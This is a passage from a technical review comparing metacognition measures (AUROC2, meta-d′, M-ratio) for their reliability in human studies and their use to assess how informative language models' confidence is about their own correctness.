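If a group of ideal observers had d′ values ranging from 1 to 2, and each person's d′ stayed constant, their AUROC2 would range from 0.66 to 0.80. With enough trials, each person's AUROC2 would be almost the same every day, so its reliability would be close to 1 even though nobody had better insight than anyone else. The M-ratio would correctly have a reliability of zero, because the observers would not differ in efficiency.

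The scores divided by their expected values give some evidence that this happens in real data:

| Raw score | Test–retest reliability, raw | Test–retest reliability, divided | Precision, raw | Precision, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Meta-d′ | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Gamma | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
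| Difference in average confidence | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Reliability fell sharply in every row, probably because people differ less once their differences in task performance are removed. Dividing by d′ also adds the error in d′ to the score, but this is a less likely explanation because precision hardly changed and in some rows improved. Still, the test–retest figures come from a single dataset, and Rahnev asks for a replication before anyone draws strong conclusions.

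Matching d′ across people would show whether AUROC2 is more reliable than the M-ratio because of stable differences in d′. A researcher would adjust the task difficulty for each person so that everyone has the same d′, check that response bias is also similar, and then measure AUROC2 on several days. If its reliability stayed near 0.7, the stable differences in AUROC2 could not come from d′. If it dropped to about 0.4, most of its apparent advantage over the M-ratio would have come from differences in d′.

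Researchers often match performance with a staircase. Weil and colleagues (2013), in *The development of metacognitive ability in adolescence*, lowered the contrast after two correct answers in a row and raised it after each error. This procedure settles at about 71% correct, where the probability of two correct answers in a row is one half.

*How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* found that pooling trials from different contrasts in a staircase gave higher scores than using a single contrast, on all five measures it examined. The increase was larger for people whose staircase had varied more. If some people's staircases always vary more than others', the inflation could be mistaken for a stable difference in insight. It would be better to use a staircase only in a practice session and then hold the difficulty fixed.

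AUROC2 varies between people even when their accuracy is nearly equal. In *Metacognitive ability correlates with hippocampal and prefrontal microstructure*, Allen and colleagues (2017) used staircases to keep accuracy at about 75%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between people. The mean AUROC2 was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.06. For an unbiased ideal observer, a 3-point change in accuracy near 75% changes AUROC2 by about 0.03, so accuracy would account for only about a fifth of the variance in AUROC2. The rest could come from insight, bias, the staircase or measurement error. Only repeated sessions could show how much of it is stable.

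### Judgements of emotion

Basu and Srinivasan (2026), in *Measurement of metacognition of emotional dimensions*, provide a second comparison of test–retest reliability. Participants looked at 60 pictures and judged whether each made them feel pleasant or unpleasant (valence) and whether their arousal was high or low. After each judgement they rated their confidence from 1 to 100. They repeated the task about two months later. The researchers ran this task in two experiments, with 29 and 28 people in the analysis, and calculated intraclass correlations between the sessions:

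| Judgement | AUROC2 | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence, 29 people | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Arousal, 29 people | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Valence, 28 people | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Arousal, 28 people | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

AUROC2 was the most reliable score in the first group, as in the Haddara data. In the second group, it was barely more reliable than the M-ratio and less reliable than meta-d′. The estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for AUROC2 and valence in the first group runs from 0.14 to 0.72, and the one for the M-ratio runs from −0.06 to 0.64. Sixty trials per session is well below the minimum that Rahnev recommends.

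For the second group, Basu and Srinivasan report a mean AUROC2 of 0.883 for valence in the first session, with a standard deviation of 0.331. These two values also cannot both be right. AUROC2 lies between 0 and 1, so even if every score were exactly 0 or 1, the standard deviation of 28 scores with that mean could be at most about 0.33, just below the reported value. The same task gave a mean of only 0.65 in the first group.

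It is also unclear what counts as a correct answer in this study. Basu and Srinivasan scored an answer as correct if it matched the category assigned by a picture database. Someone who dislikes a picture of a dog that most people find pleasant, and confidently says so, is therefore scored as making a confident error. AUROC2 could then be repeatable because people's tastes are stable. Basu and Srinivasan argue that task performance probably did not influence their scores because most correlations with d′ were not significant, but with 28 people, only correlations above about 0.37 would be. Their study therefore adds little support for AUROC2 as a trait measure, and it can't show whether AUROC2's reliability comes from stable task performance.

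### Why Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio

Rahnev recommends the M-ratio as the default because no other score clearly did better across all the tests. Raw scores depend too much on task performance, and difference scores overcorrect for it. Meta-noise performed about as well as the M-ratio and comes from an explicit model of confidence, so Rahnev expects it or a similar score to replace the M-ratio eventually. For now, the available meta-noise software is slower and runs only in Matlab.

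The recommendation applies to fairly easy tasks, with a d′ above 1 and preferably a single level of difficulty. Studies of differences between people should also collect at least 400 trials from each person. Researchers should use several scores, and should not assume that an M-ratio below 1 means information was lost between the answer and the rating, because mixed difficulty or unsteady confidence thresholds can also change the ratio.

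This advice conflicts with the case for AUROC2, which needs no model of the evidence, works directly with continuous ratings and gave more repeatable scores. The disagreement is partly about whether random error in the M-ratio is worse than the dependence of AUROC2 on d′. More data reduces the random error. If the fluctuations on different days are independent, then by the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the M-ratio over six days of 400 trials each would raise its reliability from 0.42 to about 0.81. AUROC2 still depends on d′ however many trials a person completes, so a difference in AUROC2 may reflect a difference in d′ rather than in insight.

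However, few studies can run six sessions per person, and some tasks are too hard for the M-ratio to be usable. When performance is very low, Rahnev advises checking the result with both a raw score and a difference score. Raw scores tend to be higher for people who do well on the task, and difference scores tend to be higher for people who do badly, so a result that appears with both is harder to attribute to task performance.

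## How AUROC2 and M-ratio compare on language models

In human data, the M-ratio is subject to random error and AUROC2 depends on d′, so choosing between them involves a trade-off. Researchers who work with language models have drawn opposite conclusions from this about which measure to use. In April 2026, Cacioli compared two versions of one model and recommended AUROC2. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Richard and Philippe Servajean compared three models on three tasks and recommended meta-d′ wherever the task allows it. In July 2026, Cacioli dropped the M-ratio from a revision of another study because its questions were open-ended.

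### One model in two number formats

Cacioli's comparison of AUROC2 and M-ratio came out of a failed training experiment. In earlier work, the compressed version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had its lowest M-ratio on science questions, so Cacioli trained the model to give more informative confidence on those questions. The training did not raise meta-d′. However, the low M-ratio had been measured on the compressed version, while the training was tested on the 16-bit version because the software could not compress the trained models. To see whether this mismatch explained the failure, Cacioli ran the untrained model in both formats on the same 3,000 trivia questions.

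| Subject area | Questions | Meta-d′, compressed | M-ratio, compressed | Meta-d′, 16-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 616 | 0.493 | 1.352 (1st) | 0.663 | 1.436 (2nd) |
| Geography | 581 | 0.497 | 1.210 (2nd) | 0.518 | 0.798 (3rd) |
| History | 956 | 0.415 | 0.615 (3rd) | 0.339 | 0.470 (4th) |
| Arts | 847 | 0.540 | 0.606 (4th) | 0.862 | 1.542 (1st) |

The AUROC2 values, given earlier, put the areas in the same order both times. Here they appear with standard errors from the Hanley–McNeil formula:

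| Subject area | AUROC2, compressed | AUROC2, 16-bit | Standard error, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 (1st) | 0.680 (1st) | 0.018 |
| History | 0.669 (2nd) | 0.672 (2nd) | 0.018 |
| Geography | 0.629 (3rd) | 0.668 (3rd) | 0.023 |
| Science | 0.619 (4th) | 0.643 (4th) | 0.023 |

Cacioli reports a rank correlation between the two formats of 1.00 for AUROC2 and 0.00 for the M-ratio, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. The M-ratio figure is wrong and should be −0.20. The M-ratio ranks differ by 1, 1, 1 and 3 places, so the squared differences add up to 12, and the standard formula gives 1 − 6 × 12/(4 × 15) = −0.20. The error hardly matters, because a correlation over only four areas is weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings of four items match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

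The stable order of AUROC2 is also partly due to chance. In the 16-bit version, arts, history and geography are within 0.012 of each other. History leads geography by 0.004, with a standard error of about 0.03, so even if the measured values were exactly right, a new sample of questions would reverse the two about 45% of the time. Only the lead of arts over science in the compressed version, 0.091, is clearly larger than chance would produce. In the 16-bit version, that lead is 0.037, little more than one standard error.

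The M-ratios are much less certain. Three of the eight d′ values are below 0.5, where dividing by d′ magnifies errors. In Cacioli's own test of the training, the 95% interval for the difference in science meta-d′ between two of the trained models ran from −0.46 to 0.42, which implies a standard error of about 0.16 for each model's meta-d′. If the untrained model's error was similar, dividing it by the 16-bit d′ of 0.461 gives an error of about 0.35 in the M-ratio, before counting any error in d′. The change in arts, from 0.606 to 1.542, is harder to attribute to chance because it is about two and a half standard errors by the same rough method, though it is also the largest of four changes.

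The order of the areas by M-ratio changed even when the number format stayed the same, although Cacioli attributes the new order to the format. In the earlier work, on 5,000 other trivia questions, the compressed model's M-ratio in science was 0.788, the lowest of the four areas. On the 3,000 new questions, the same compressed model's M-ratio in science was 1.352, the highest. (Cacioli writes that arts was the worst area in both samples, which contradicts the 0.788 for science in the paper's introduction.) The model also sampled its words at a temperature of 1, so its answers would have varied even if Cacioli had run the same version twice. A repeat run would show how much of the reordering comes from the format. Without one, the study only weakly supports the claim that compression changes metacognition, though it is good evidence that M-ratios are unreliable at this d′ and sample size.

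### Three models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean used tasks with a real d′ to test GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, all released in 2025. The models judged whether a sentence or part of one was positive or negative (task A), whether a sentence came from speech or writing (task B), and whether someone had deleted a "the" (task C). Each sentence began a new conversation, and the model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 together.

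Each model judged 10,000 sentences in each of tasks B and C, and 20,000 in task A because d′ was above 3 and errors were rare. The M-ratios come from the *HMeta-d* software, set to include the uncertainty in d′. The last column below shows the AUROC2 of an unbiased ideal observer with the same meta-d′ and a continuous confidence scale, calculated with the formula derived earlier.

| Task and model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 | AUROC2 implied by meta-d′ |
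|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| A, DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| A, Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| B, GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| B, DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| B, Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| C, GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| C, DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
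| C, Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT-5 is the clearest example of the problem with AUROC2. Its M-ratio barely changes between tasks, from 0.83 to 0.87, but its AUROC2 falls from 0.87 in task A to 0.73 in task B. Someone who saw only AUROC2 would conclude that GPT-5 has worse insight into its judgements about speech and writing. Across all nine combinations, AUROC2 has a rank correlation of 0.90 with d′ and 0.67 with the M-ratio.

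Within a task, the two scores mostly agree. DeepSeek comes last on both in tasks A and B, and GPT-5 comes first on both in tasks B and C. In task C, GPT-5's d′ is more than twice that of the other models, which inflates its lead in AUROC2, but its M-ratio is also the highest.

AUROC2 and M-ratio can disagree when both the model and the task differ. Servajean and Servajean illustrate this with DeepSeek in task A and Mistral in task B. Mistral has the higher M-ratio, 0.77 against 0.69, and DeepSeek has the higher AUROC2, 0.80 against 0.67. Both differences are statistically significant. Their results also contain a clearer example. GPT-5 in task B has a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek in task A, 0.87 against 0.69, but DeepSeek's AUROC2 is higher by 0.08, and the 95% intervals do not overlap on either score. The two scores rank nine of the 36 possible pairs in opposite orders, though some of the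 differences are too small to matter.

Differences in d′ probably do not explain the whole fall in AUROC2 between tasks. The models used the full five-point scale only in task A, and Mistral used little more than two points in the other tasks. Coarse ratings create ties, which lower AUROC2. The observed AUROC2 is at most 0.04 below the value implied by meta-d′ in task A, but 0.07 to 0.13 below it in tasks B and C. GPT-5's AUROC2 fell by 0.15 from task A to task B, while its meta-d′ implies a fall of 0.08. Ties are a likely reason for the rest, although response bias may contribute. The correlation of 0.90 therefore partly reflects how the models used the scale, and a finer confidence signal might have given smaller differences between tasks.

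A prompt can easily change response bias, which also affects AUROC2. In a separate experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two possible mistakes carried a high risk. In task C, GPT-5's criterion was −1.43 when they named one mistake and 0.77 when they named the other. They did not collect confidence ratings, so the effect on AUROC2 is unknown, but researchers who compare AUROC2 across prompts should check the criterion too.

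The M-ratios depend on the equal-variance model. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that this model is easier to defend when the participant sees two stimuli and chooses between them than in their tasks, which presented one sentence at a time. In tasks A and B, an answer counts as correct if it matches the label in a public dataset, and some of those labels may be wrong.

### Why the advice differs

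The two studies worked under nearly opposite conditions.

| | Two number formats | Three two-choice tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trials behind each score | 581 to 956 | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Range of d′ | 0.37 to 0.89 | 1.24 to 3.27 |
| Source of d′ | Confidence and correctness | Stimulus and answer |
| Typical uncertainty of the M-ratio (95%) | At least ±0.5 | ±0.03 to ±0.12 |

With a low d′ and only a few hundred questions, random error dominates the M-ratio, so Cacioli had good reason to prefer a score that does not divide by a small d′. With thousands of trials and a d′ well above 1, that error nearly disappears, but AUROC2 still depends on d′ regardless of the number of trials.

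A smaller sample alone would have changed the second study's conclusions. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so it would be about four times as large with 600 trials as with 10,000. GPT-5's M-ratio in task B would then be 0.87 ± 0.23, too imprecise to distinguish from DeepSeek's 0.65. The gap in AUROC2 between DeepSeek in task A and Mistral in task B would still be more than three standard errors. Relying on AUROC2 alone is therefore risky in a small study whose tasks differ widely in d′, because it can show a clear difference that comes from task performance while the M-ratio is too noisy to reveal the mistake.

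The studies also had different aims. Cacioli needed a ranking of subject areas that would stay the same when the format changed, while Servajean and Servajean wanted to know how much of the available evidence the confidence rating reflects. AUROC2 cannot measure that without some adjustment for d′, even if it is stable.

### Why open-ended questions have no type 1 d′

A trivia question does not present one of two stimuli, so the d′ in the first study was not a type 1 d′. To calculate it, Cacioli used each answer's average log-probability per token as confidence and sorted the answers into eight groups, from least to most confident. Cacioli then treated correct and wrong answers as the two stimuli, and the upper four and lower four groups as the two responses. A group's position within its half served as the confidence rating.

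In this arrangement, d′ measures how well a split between high and low confidence separates correct from wrong answers, and meta-d′ measures how well the finer order inside each half separates them. Both describe the same ROC curve of confidence against correctness. If confidence follows two bell curves of equal spread, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones, M-ratio is 1 no matter how well confidence separates the two. A ratio above or below 1 reflects the shape of the ROC curve or sampling error, not how much of the evidence behind the answer was still available for the confidence rating. This is how the M-ratio in arts could more than double between formats while AUROC2 fell slightly.

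Cacioli used the same arrangement in the first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered 5,000 questions from the test set TriviaQA and 3,000 from another, Natural Questions, at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. These are the results for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1, along with the AUROC2 values after Cacioli corrected the marking in July:

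| Model | M-ratio, first version | AUROC2, first version | AUROC2, July revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.852 | 0.861 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 1.048 | 0.843 | 0.847 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.983 | 0.838 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 1.048 | 0.752 | 0.760 |

The rankings by AUROC2 and M-ratio had a rank correlation of −0.63, so they were not fully inverted, although the first version described them that way. Llama-3-8B-Base, for example, was second on AUROC2 and tied for first on M-ratio. The first version also concluded that Mistral was the best at telling right from wrong answers but the worst at monitoring itself. A simpler explanation for Mistral's low M-ratio is that its confidence had the most unequal spread of the language models, which pushes the ratio away from 1 under a statistical model that assumes equal spread.

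Servajean and Servajean are less strict about open-ended questions than Cacioli is in the July revision. They note that researchers can in practice relabel open-ended answers as correct or incorrect and fit meta-d′, but warn that doing so may violate its assumptions. Cacioli's position is sounder when d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same confidence signal, because the ratio then includes no independent measure of task performance.

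### When the marking is wrong

AUROC2 avoids this problem, but it depends on knowing which answers are correct. Cacioli's original scoring program accepted an answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly or almost exactly. A model could therefore get no credit for putting the right name inside a long sentence, and Mistral's answers were the wordiest of the four. The revised program, which Cacioli checked against human judgements, also accepts answers that contain a listed one. Mistral's AUROC2 dropped from 0.855 in the second version to 0.792, moving it from first place to third.

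Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why such errors are dangerous. If marking errors have nothing to do with confidence, they pull AUROC2 towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Then

measured AUROC2 − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC2 − 0.5)

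Random errors shrink the scores of all confidence signals tested on the same answers by the same factor, so apart from adding noise, they do not favour any signal.

Scoring errors that correlate with confidence can produce a high AUROC2 even when confidence is uninformative. Suppose a model gives 80 short answers and 20 long ones, and gets three quarters of each right. It has high confidence in every short answer and low confidence in every long one. Its AUROC2 is 0.5, because 80% of both its correct and its wrong answers have high confidence. A scoring program that marks every long answer wrong would count 60 short answers as correct, and 20 short and 20 long answers as wrong. All the answers marked correct would then have high confidence, compared with half of those marked wrong, and AUROC2 would rise to 0.75.

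Something similar probably happened with Mistral. Accepting the answers that the program had wrongly rejected lowered AUROC2. It would have risen if those answers had confidence scores as high as Mistral's other correct answers, so their scores must have been lower.

Santilli and colleagues tested seven ways of marking answers with four models, four datasets and eight confidence signals. Answer length, used as a confidence signal, did about as well as real signals when the marking relied on overlap or similarity between texts, but it came last when another language model did the marking. They compared the marking methods with human judgements of 450 answers and recommend using a language model as the judge, validated against human judgements. They also warn against using the same model to judge the answers and produce the confidence signal, because its errors could then affect both.

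Multiple-choice and numerical answers are safer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that an exact match on an option letter or a number does not depend on length, unless the program fails to find an option more often in long replies and counts those replies as wrong. Exact matching does not protect free-text answers, as Mistral's case shows.

Marking errors remain in Cacioli's revised results. In a further blinded check, 18.4% of the answers that the program still rejected were correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. If these errors were unrelated to confidence and every accepted answer was right, a true AUROC2 of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.74. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models in this study is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

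*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) reported a more extreme case. Twenty models answered 524 questions, then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC2 of 0.031, which would mean its confidence was almost always higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. Cacioli later retracted this result after tracing it to a scoring error. With the corrected scoring, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers and made only six errors, too few to tell whether its withdrawals depended on correctness. An AUROC2 so far below 0.5 is a good reason to check the scoring before looking for an explanation in the model.

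### What the open-ended study found without the M-ratio

Cacioli reports a normalised form of meta-I instead of the M-ratio. Meta-I is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, and the normalised form is the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the confidence signal removes. The highest of the four models' scores was 1.98 times the lowest, which was Gemma-2's. Meta-I ranked the models in the same order as AUROC2 on both question sets, so it did not change any conclusion about them.

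The TriviaQA results differed widely between subjects:

| Normalised meta-I | Llama-3-Instruct | Mistral | Llama-3-Base | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
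| Popular culture | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |

Science is the weakest subject for all four models. In the first version of the study, science had the highest M-ratio of the four subjects for both Mistral and Llama-3-Base. The corrected marking may explain part of this large reversal, but science already had the lowest AUROC2 in both formats of the first study.

Raising the temperature lowered accuracy in all four models. Meta-I changed by less than 0.03 in three of them between temperatures of 0.3 and 1. In Llama-3-Base it rose by 0.10, so this model's confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell.

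The z-ROC slopes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. The equal-variance model requires a slope of 1, so in some language models confidence was spread differently for correct and wrong answers. The first version put Mistral's slope at 0.57, below the corrected range, which suggests that marking errors or the fitting method can also affect the slope.

The same study produced the abstention results described earlier, in which keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy. With corrected marking, meta-I and AUROC2 both ranked the four models in the same order as their gains in accuracy. The rank correlation between meta-I and the gain was 0.80 with the old marking. The match under corrected marking is what one would hope for in practice, though four models is a small sample.

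This study requires token probabilities, so researchers cannot easily repeat it on the strongest commercial models. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Claude models have never returned token probabilities, and Gemini models stopped returning them with version 3.1 Pro. Of the leading commercial families the paper tested, only GPT still provided them across several releases. Most comparisons of commercial models therefore use stated confidence.

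### AUROC2 surveys of recent models

The largest such comparison is *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, also by Cacioli. It covers 33 models tested in March and April 2026 on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a four-option test of school, university and professional subjects. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for the families with more than one model:

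| Family | Models | Mean AUROC2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 8 | 0.777 | 0.708–0.806 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0.740 | 0.716–0.769 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 0.695 | 0.582–0.800 |
| Google Gemini | 7 | 0.693 | 0.623–0.765 |
| Qwen | 4 | 0.669 | 0.621–0.745 |
| Google Gemma | 5 | 0.573 | 0.498–0.771 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and Gemma 3 1B the lowest, but their accuracy also differed, at 95% and 39%, so the table does not show which family's confidence is most informative for its level of accuracy. Accuracy does not fully explain the scores, though. Of the six groups of subjects, the models were least accurate on applied professional questions, yet their confidence was most informative there, with a mean AUROC2 of 0.750. It was least informative in natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655).

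Models' overall AUROC2 scores were fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.87 across models between two random halves of the questions. A single model's profile over the six subject groups was not repeatable, with a typical correlation of only 0.16, because half of the 198 combinations of model and subject group had 20 errors or fewer. The order of subject groups across all 33 models is therefore more reliable than any particular model's strengths and weaknesses.

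The survey also shows that AUROC2 can rise because a model becomes less confident in its errors or because it makes fewer of them. AUROC2 rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Cacioli looked at 80 questions that Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly with a confidence of 70 or more. Opus 4.5 still got 65% of them wrong, but its confidence on those was 7.9 points lower. The rise from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B came mostly from fewer errors. Gemma 4 correctly answered 83% of the 321 questions that Gemma 3 had confidently got wrong, and its confidence on the rest hardly changed.

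Faulty confidence values can distort results as much as faulty marking. In the first version of the survey, GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC2 of 0.530. The program that read the model's 1,500 replies had failed to find a confidence rating in 980 of them and had filled in 50 each time. Without these filled-in values, AUROC2 was 0.800, but that figure is also uncertain because the 518 remaining questions are not a random sample.

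Some researchers use a type 2 d′ instead. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, three commercial models answered TriviaQA questions and reported in a separate conversation, with yes or no, whether they knew the answer. The published percentages also make it possible to work out the share of errors that each model flagged with a "no", and its AUROC2:

| Model | Accuracy | Type 2 d′ | Errors flagged | AUROC2 |
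|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.95 | 48% | 0.66 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 0.94 | 23% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 0.68 | 12% | 0.54 |

Type 2 d′ makes GPT 5.2 and Claude look equal, although Claude flagged twice the share of its errors that GPT 5.2 did. Type 2 d′ is calculated from the type 2 hit and false-alarm rates and is essentially the unsound measure that Kunimoto and colleagues proposed in 2001. AUROC2 separates the two models, but with only two confidence levels it also depends on how readily a model answers "no", which GPT 5.2 did on 7% of questions and Claude on 18%.

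As models improve, easy tests leave too few errors to analyse. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell apart items from different sources. In its first experiment, every model was right about all the imagined items, so AUROC2 depended entirely on the other items. The study treats AUROC2 as undefined when confidence never varies, whereas the pair count gives 0.5, so averages from different studies may not be comparable.

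A model's AUROC2 on one test is also a poor guide to its AUROC2 on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUROC2 of 0.767 on MMLU, but *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports 0.584 for the model's stated confidence on mathematics problems. On the same problems, GPT-5 mini scored 0.638 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.686. Across the 20 models tested on both MMLU and the test with the keep-or-withdraw choice, the rank correlation between the two AUROC2 values was 0.00, even after Cacioli corrected the scoring error.

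## What AUROC2 cannot show about the structure of metacognition

AUROC2 summarises all of a participant's confidence ratings in one number, so people or models with quite different strengths and weaknesses can have the same score. Researchers can recover some of the lost information by looking at the ROC curve or scoring parts of the data separately. Finding out why confidence is uninformative takes further measurements, and the M-ratio helps less than one might expect.

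### Three causes of the same score

Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah judge tilted patches without response bias, and each has an AUROC2 of 0.66. Dana and Eli use a continuous confidence scale. Dana has a d′ of 1 and ideal confidence, while Eli has a d′ of 2 but a meta-d′ of 1. Farah has a d′ and meta-d′ of 2, but her scale has only "high" and "low", and she chooses "high" only when the evidence lies more than 1.5 standard deviations from the criterion.

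The three would benefit from different changes:

| Change | Dana's AUROC2 | Eli's AUROC2 | Farah's AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| d′ rises by 1, M-ratio stays the same | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Confidence uses all the evidence | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Confidence scale becomes continuous | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Dana lacks evidence, so she needs a longer look at the patches or higher contrast. Training in how to rate confidence could not help her, because her ratings already use everything she saw. Eli sees the patches well, but his confidence ratings use only half of his sensitivity. Farah only needs a finer confidence scale.

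Dana, Eli and Farah have M-ratios of 1, 0.5 and 1, so only Eli's confidence is inefficient. Dana and Farah differ in d′. Eli and Farah can't be told apart by AUROC2 and d′ alone, but they can be by counting ties. Farah gives both answers the same rating in 62% of her pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and Eli has no ties.

### Curves with the same area

Two ROC curves can enclose the same area and still have different shapes. To describe the shape, researchers often convert the type 2 hit and false-alarm rates to z-values and plot one against the other. If confidence follows one bell curve among correct answers and another among wrong ones, perhaps after a strictly increasing rescaling, the points lie on a straight line:

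z(hit rate) = a + b × z(false-alarm rate)

The z-ROC slope b is the standard deviation of confidence among wrong answers divided by that among correct ones. The area under the original curve is Φ(a/√(1 + b²)), so many combinations of the intercept a and slope b give the same AUROC2.

Take two models with an AUROC2 of 0.80 and slopes of 0.78 and 1.18, the lowest and highest that Cacioli measured in language models. The values of a are then 1.07 and 1.30. A user accepts every answer above some confidence threshold and rejects the rest:

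| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted, slope 0.78 | Correct answers accepted, slope 1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41% | 26% |
| 10% | 53% | 42% |
| 28% | 73% | 73% |
| 50% | 86% | 90% |
| 75% | 94% | 98% |

The curves cross where the user accepts 28% of the wrong answers. Below that rate the first model is better, because its confidence varies more among correct answers and more of them reach the top of the range. If each model gives 700 correct and 300 wrong answers, a user who can tolerate 15 wrong answers gets 290 correct ones from the first model and 183 from the second.

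The second model suits a user who wants to discard only the worst answers. Its confidence varies more among wrong answers, so more of them have very low ratings. If the user sets each model's confidence threshold to keep 95% of its correct answers, 77% of the first model's wrong answers also remain, compared with 61% of the second's.

If one model's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, that model is better at every threshold. If the curves cross, the better model depends on the threshold, and a user who knows roughly how many errors they can tolerate should compare hit rates at the corresponding false-alarm rate. Those hit rates are less precise than AUROC2, because in a test with 60 wrong answers a false-alarm rate of 5% corresponds to only three answers, while AUROC2 uses every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer.

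### Easy and hard questions in one score

A participant can also earn a high AUROC2 by recognising which questions are hard. Suppose a two-choice test has 100 easy questions, of which the participant gets 90 right, and 100 hard ones, of which the participant gets 50 right. The participant reports high confidence on every easy question and low confidence on every hard one. Within each level the ratings never vary, so AUROC2 is 0.5. Over the whole test it is 0.74, because most pairs compare answers from different levels:

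| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | Easy questions | 900 | 450 (all ties) |
| Hard questions | Hard questions | 2,500 | 1,250 (all ties) |
| Easy questions | Hard questions | 4,500 | 4,500 (all wins) |
| Hard questions | Easy questions | 500 | 0 (all losses) |
| Total | | 8,400 | 6,200 |

The participant is right 70% of the time overall. An unbiased ideal observer with the same accuracy on questions of equal difficulty would have an AUROC2 of only 0.67.

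Dividing meta-d′ by d′ makes the problem worse. If the participant has no response bias, the overall accuracy gives a d′ of 1.05. The type 2 hit rate is 90/140 and the false-alarm rate is 10/60. An ideal observer would need a d′ of about 2.1 to produce these rates, so meta-d′ is about 2.1. The M-ratio is therefore about 2, twice the theoretical ideal, even though the participant cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at either level.

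In *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, Rahnev and Fleming describe an extreme case in which half the trials show a patch with no contrast and half show one with full contrast. Everyone guesses with low confidence on the first kind and answers the second kind correctly with high confidence. All participants therefore get the same high score, even if their metacognitive ability differs.

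The inflated staircase scores mentioned earlier came from an experiment in which 31 people each completed 500 trials, judging which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. Rahnev and Fleming first scored only the trials at each person's most common contrast, about 122 per person, and then scored all the trials together. Average d′ did not differ significantly between the two analyses, but including all contrasts raised AUROC2 by 0.034 and the M-ratio by 0.178. In standard deviations, the increases were almost the same, at 0.57 and 0.59. The result held when they used random samples to equalise the number of trials.

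The average increase in AUROC2 across participants is stronger evidence that variable contrast causes inflation than the correlation of 0.43 between each participant's inflation and how much their contrast varied. Inflation is the overall score minus the score at a single contrast, so a low single-contrast score automatically makes it larger. Participants with more variable contrast also had lower single-contrast scores (a correlation of −0.64), which could account for some of the 0.43 correlation. The average increase does not have this problem.

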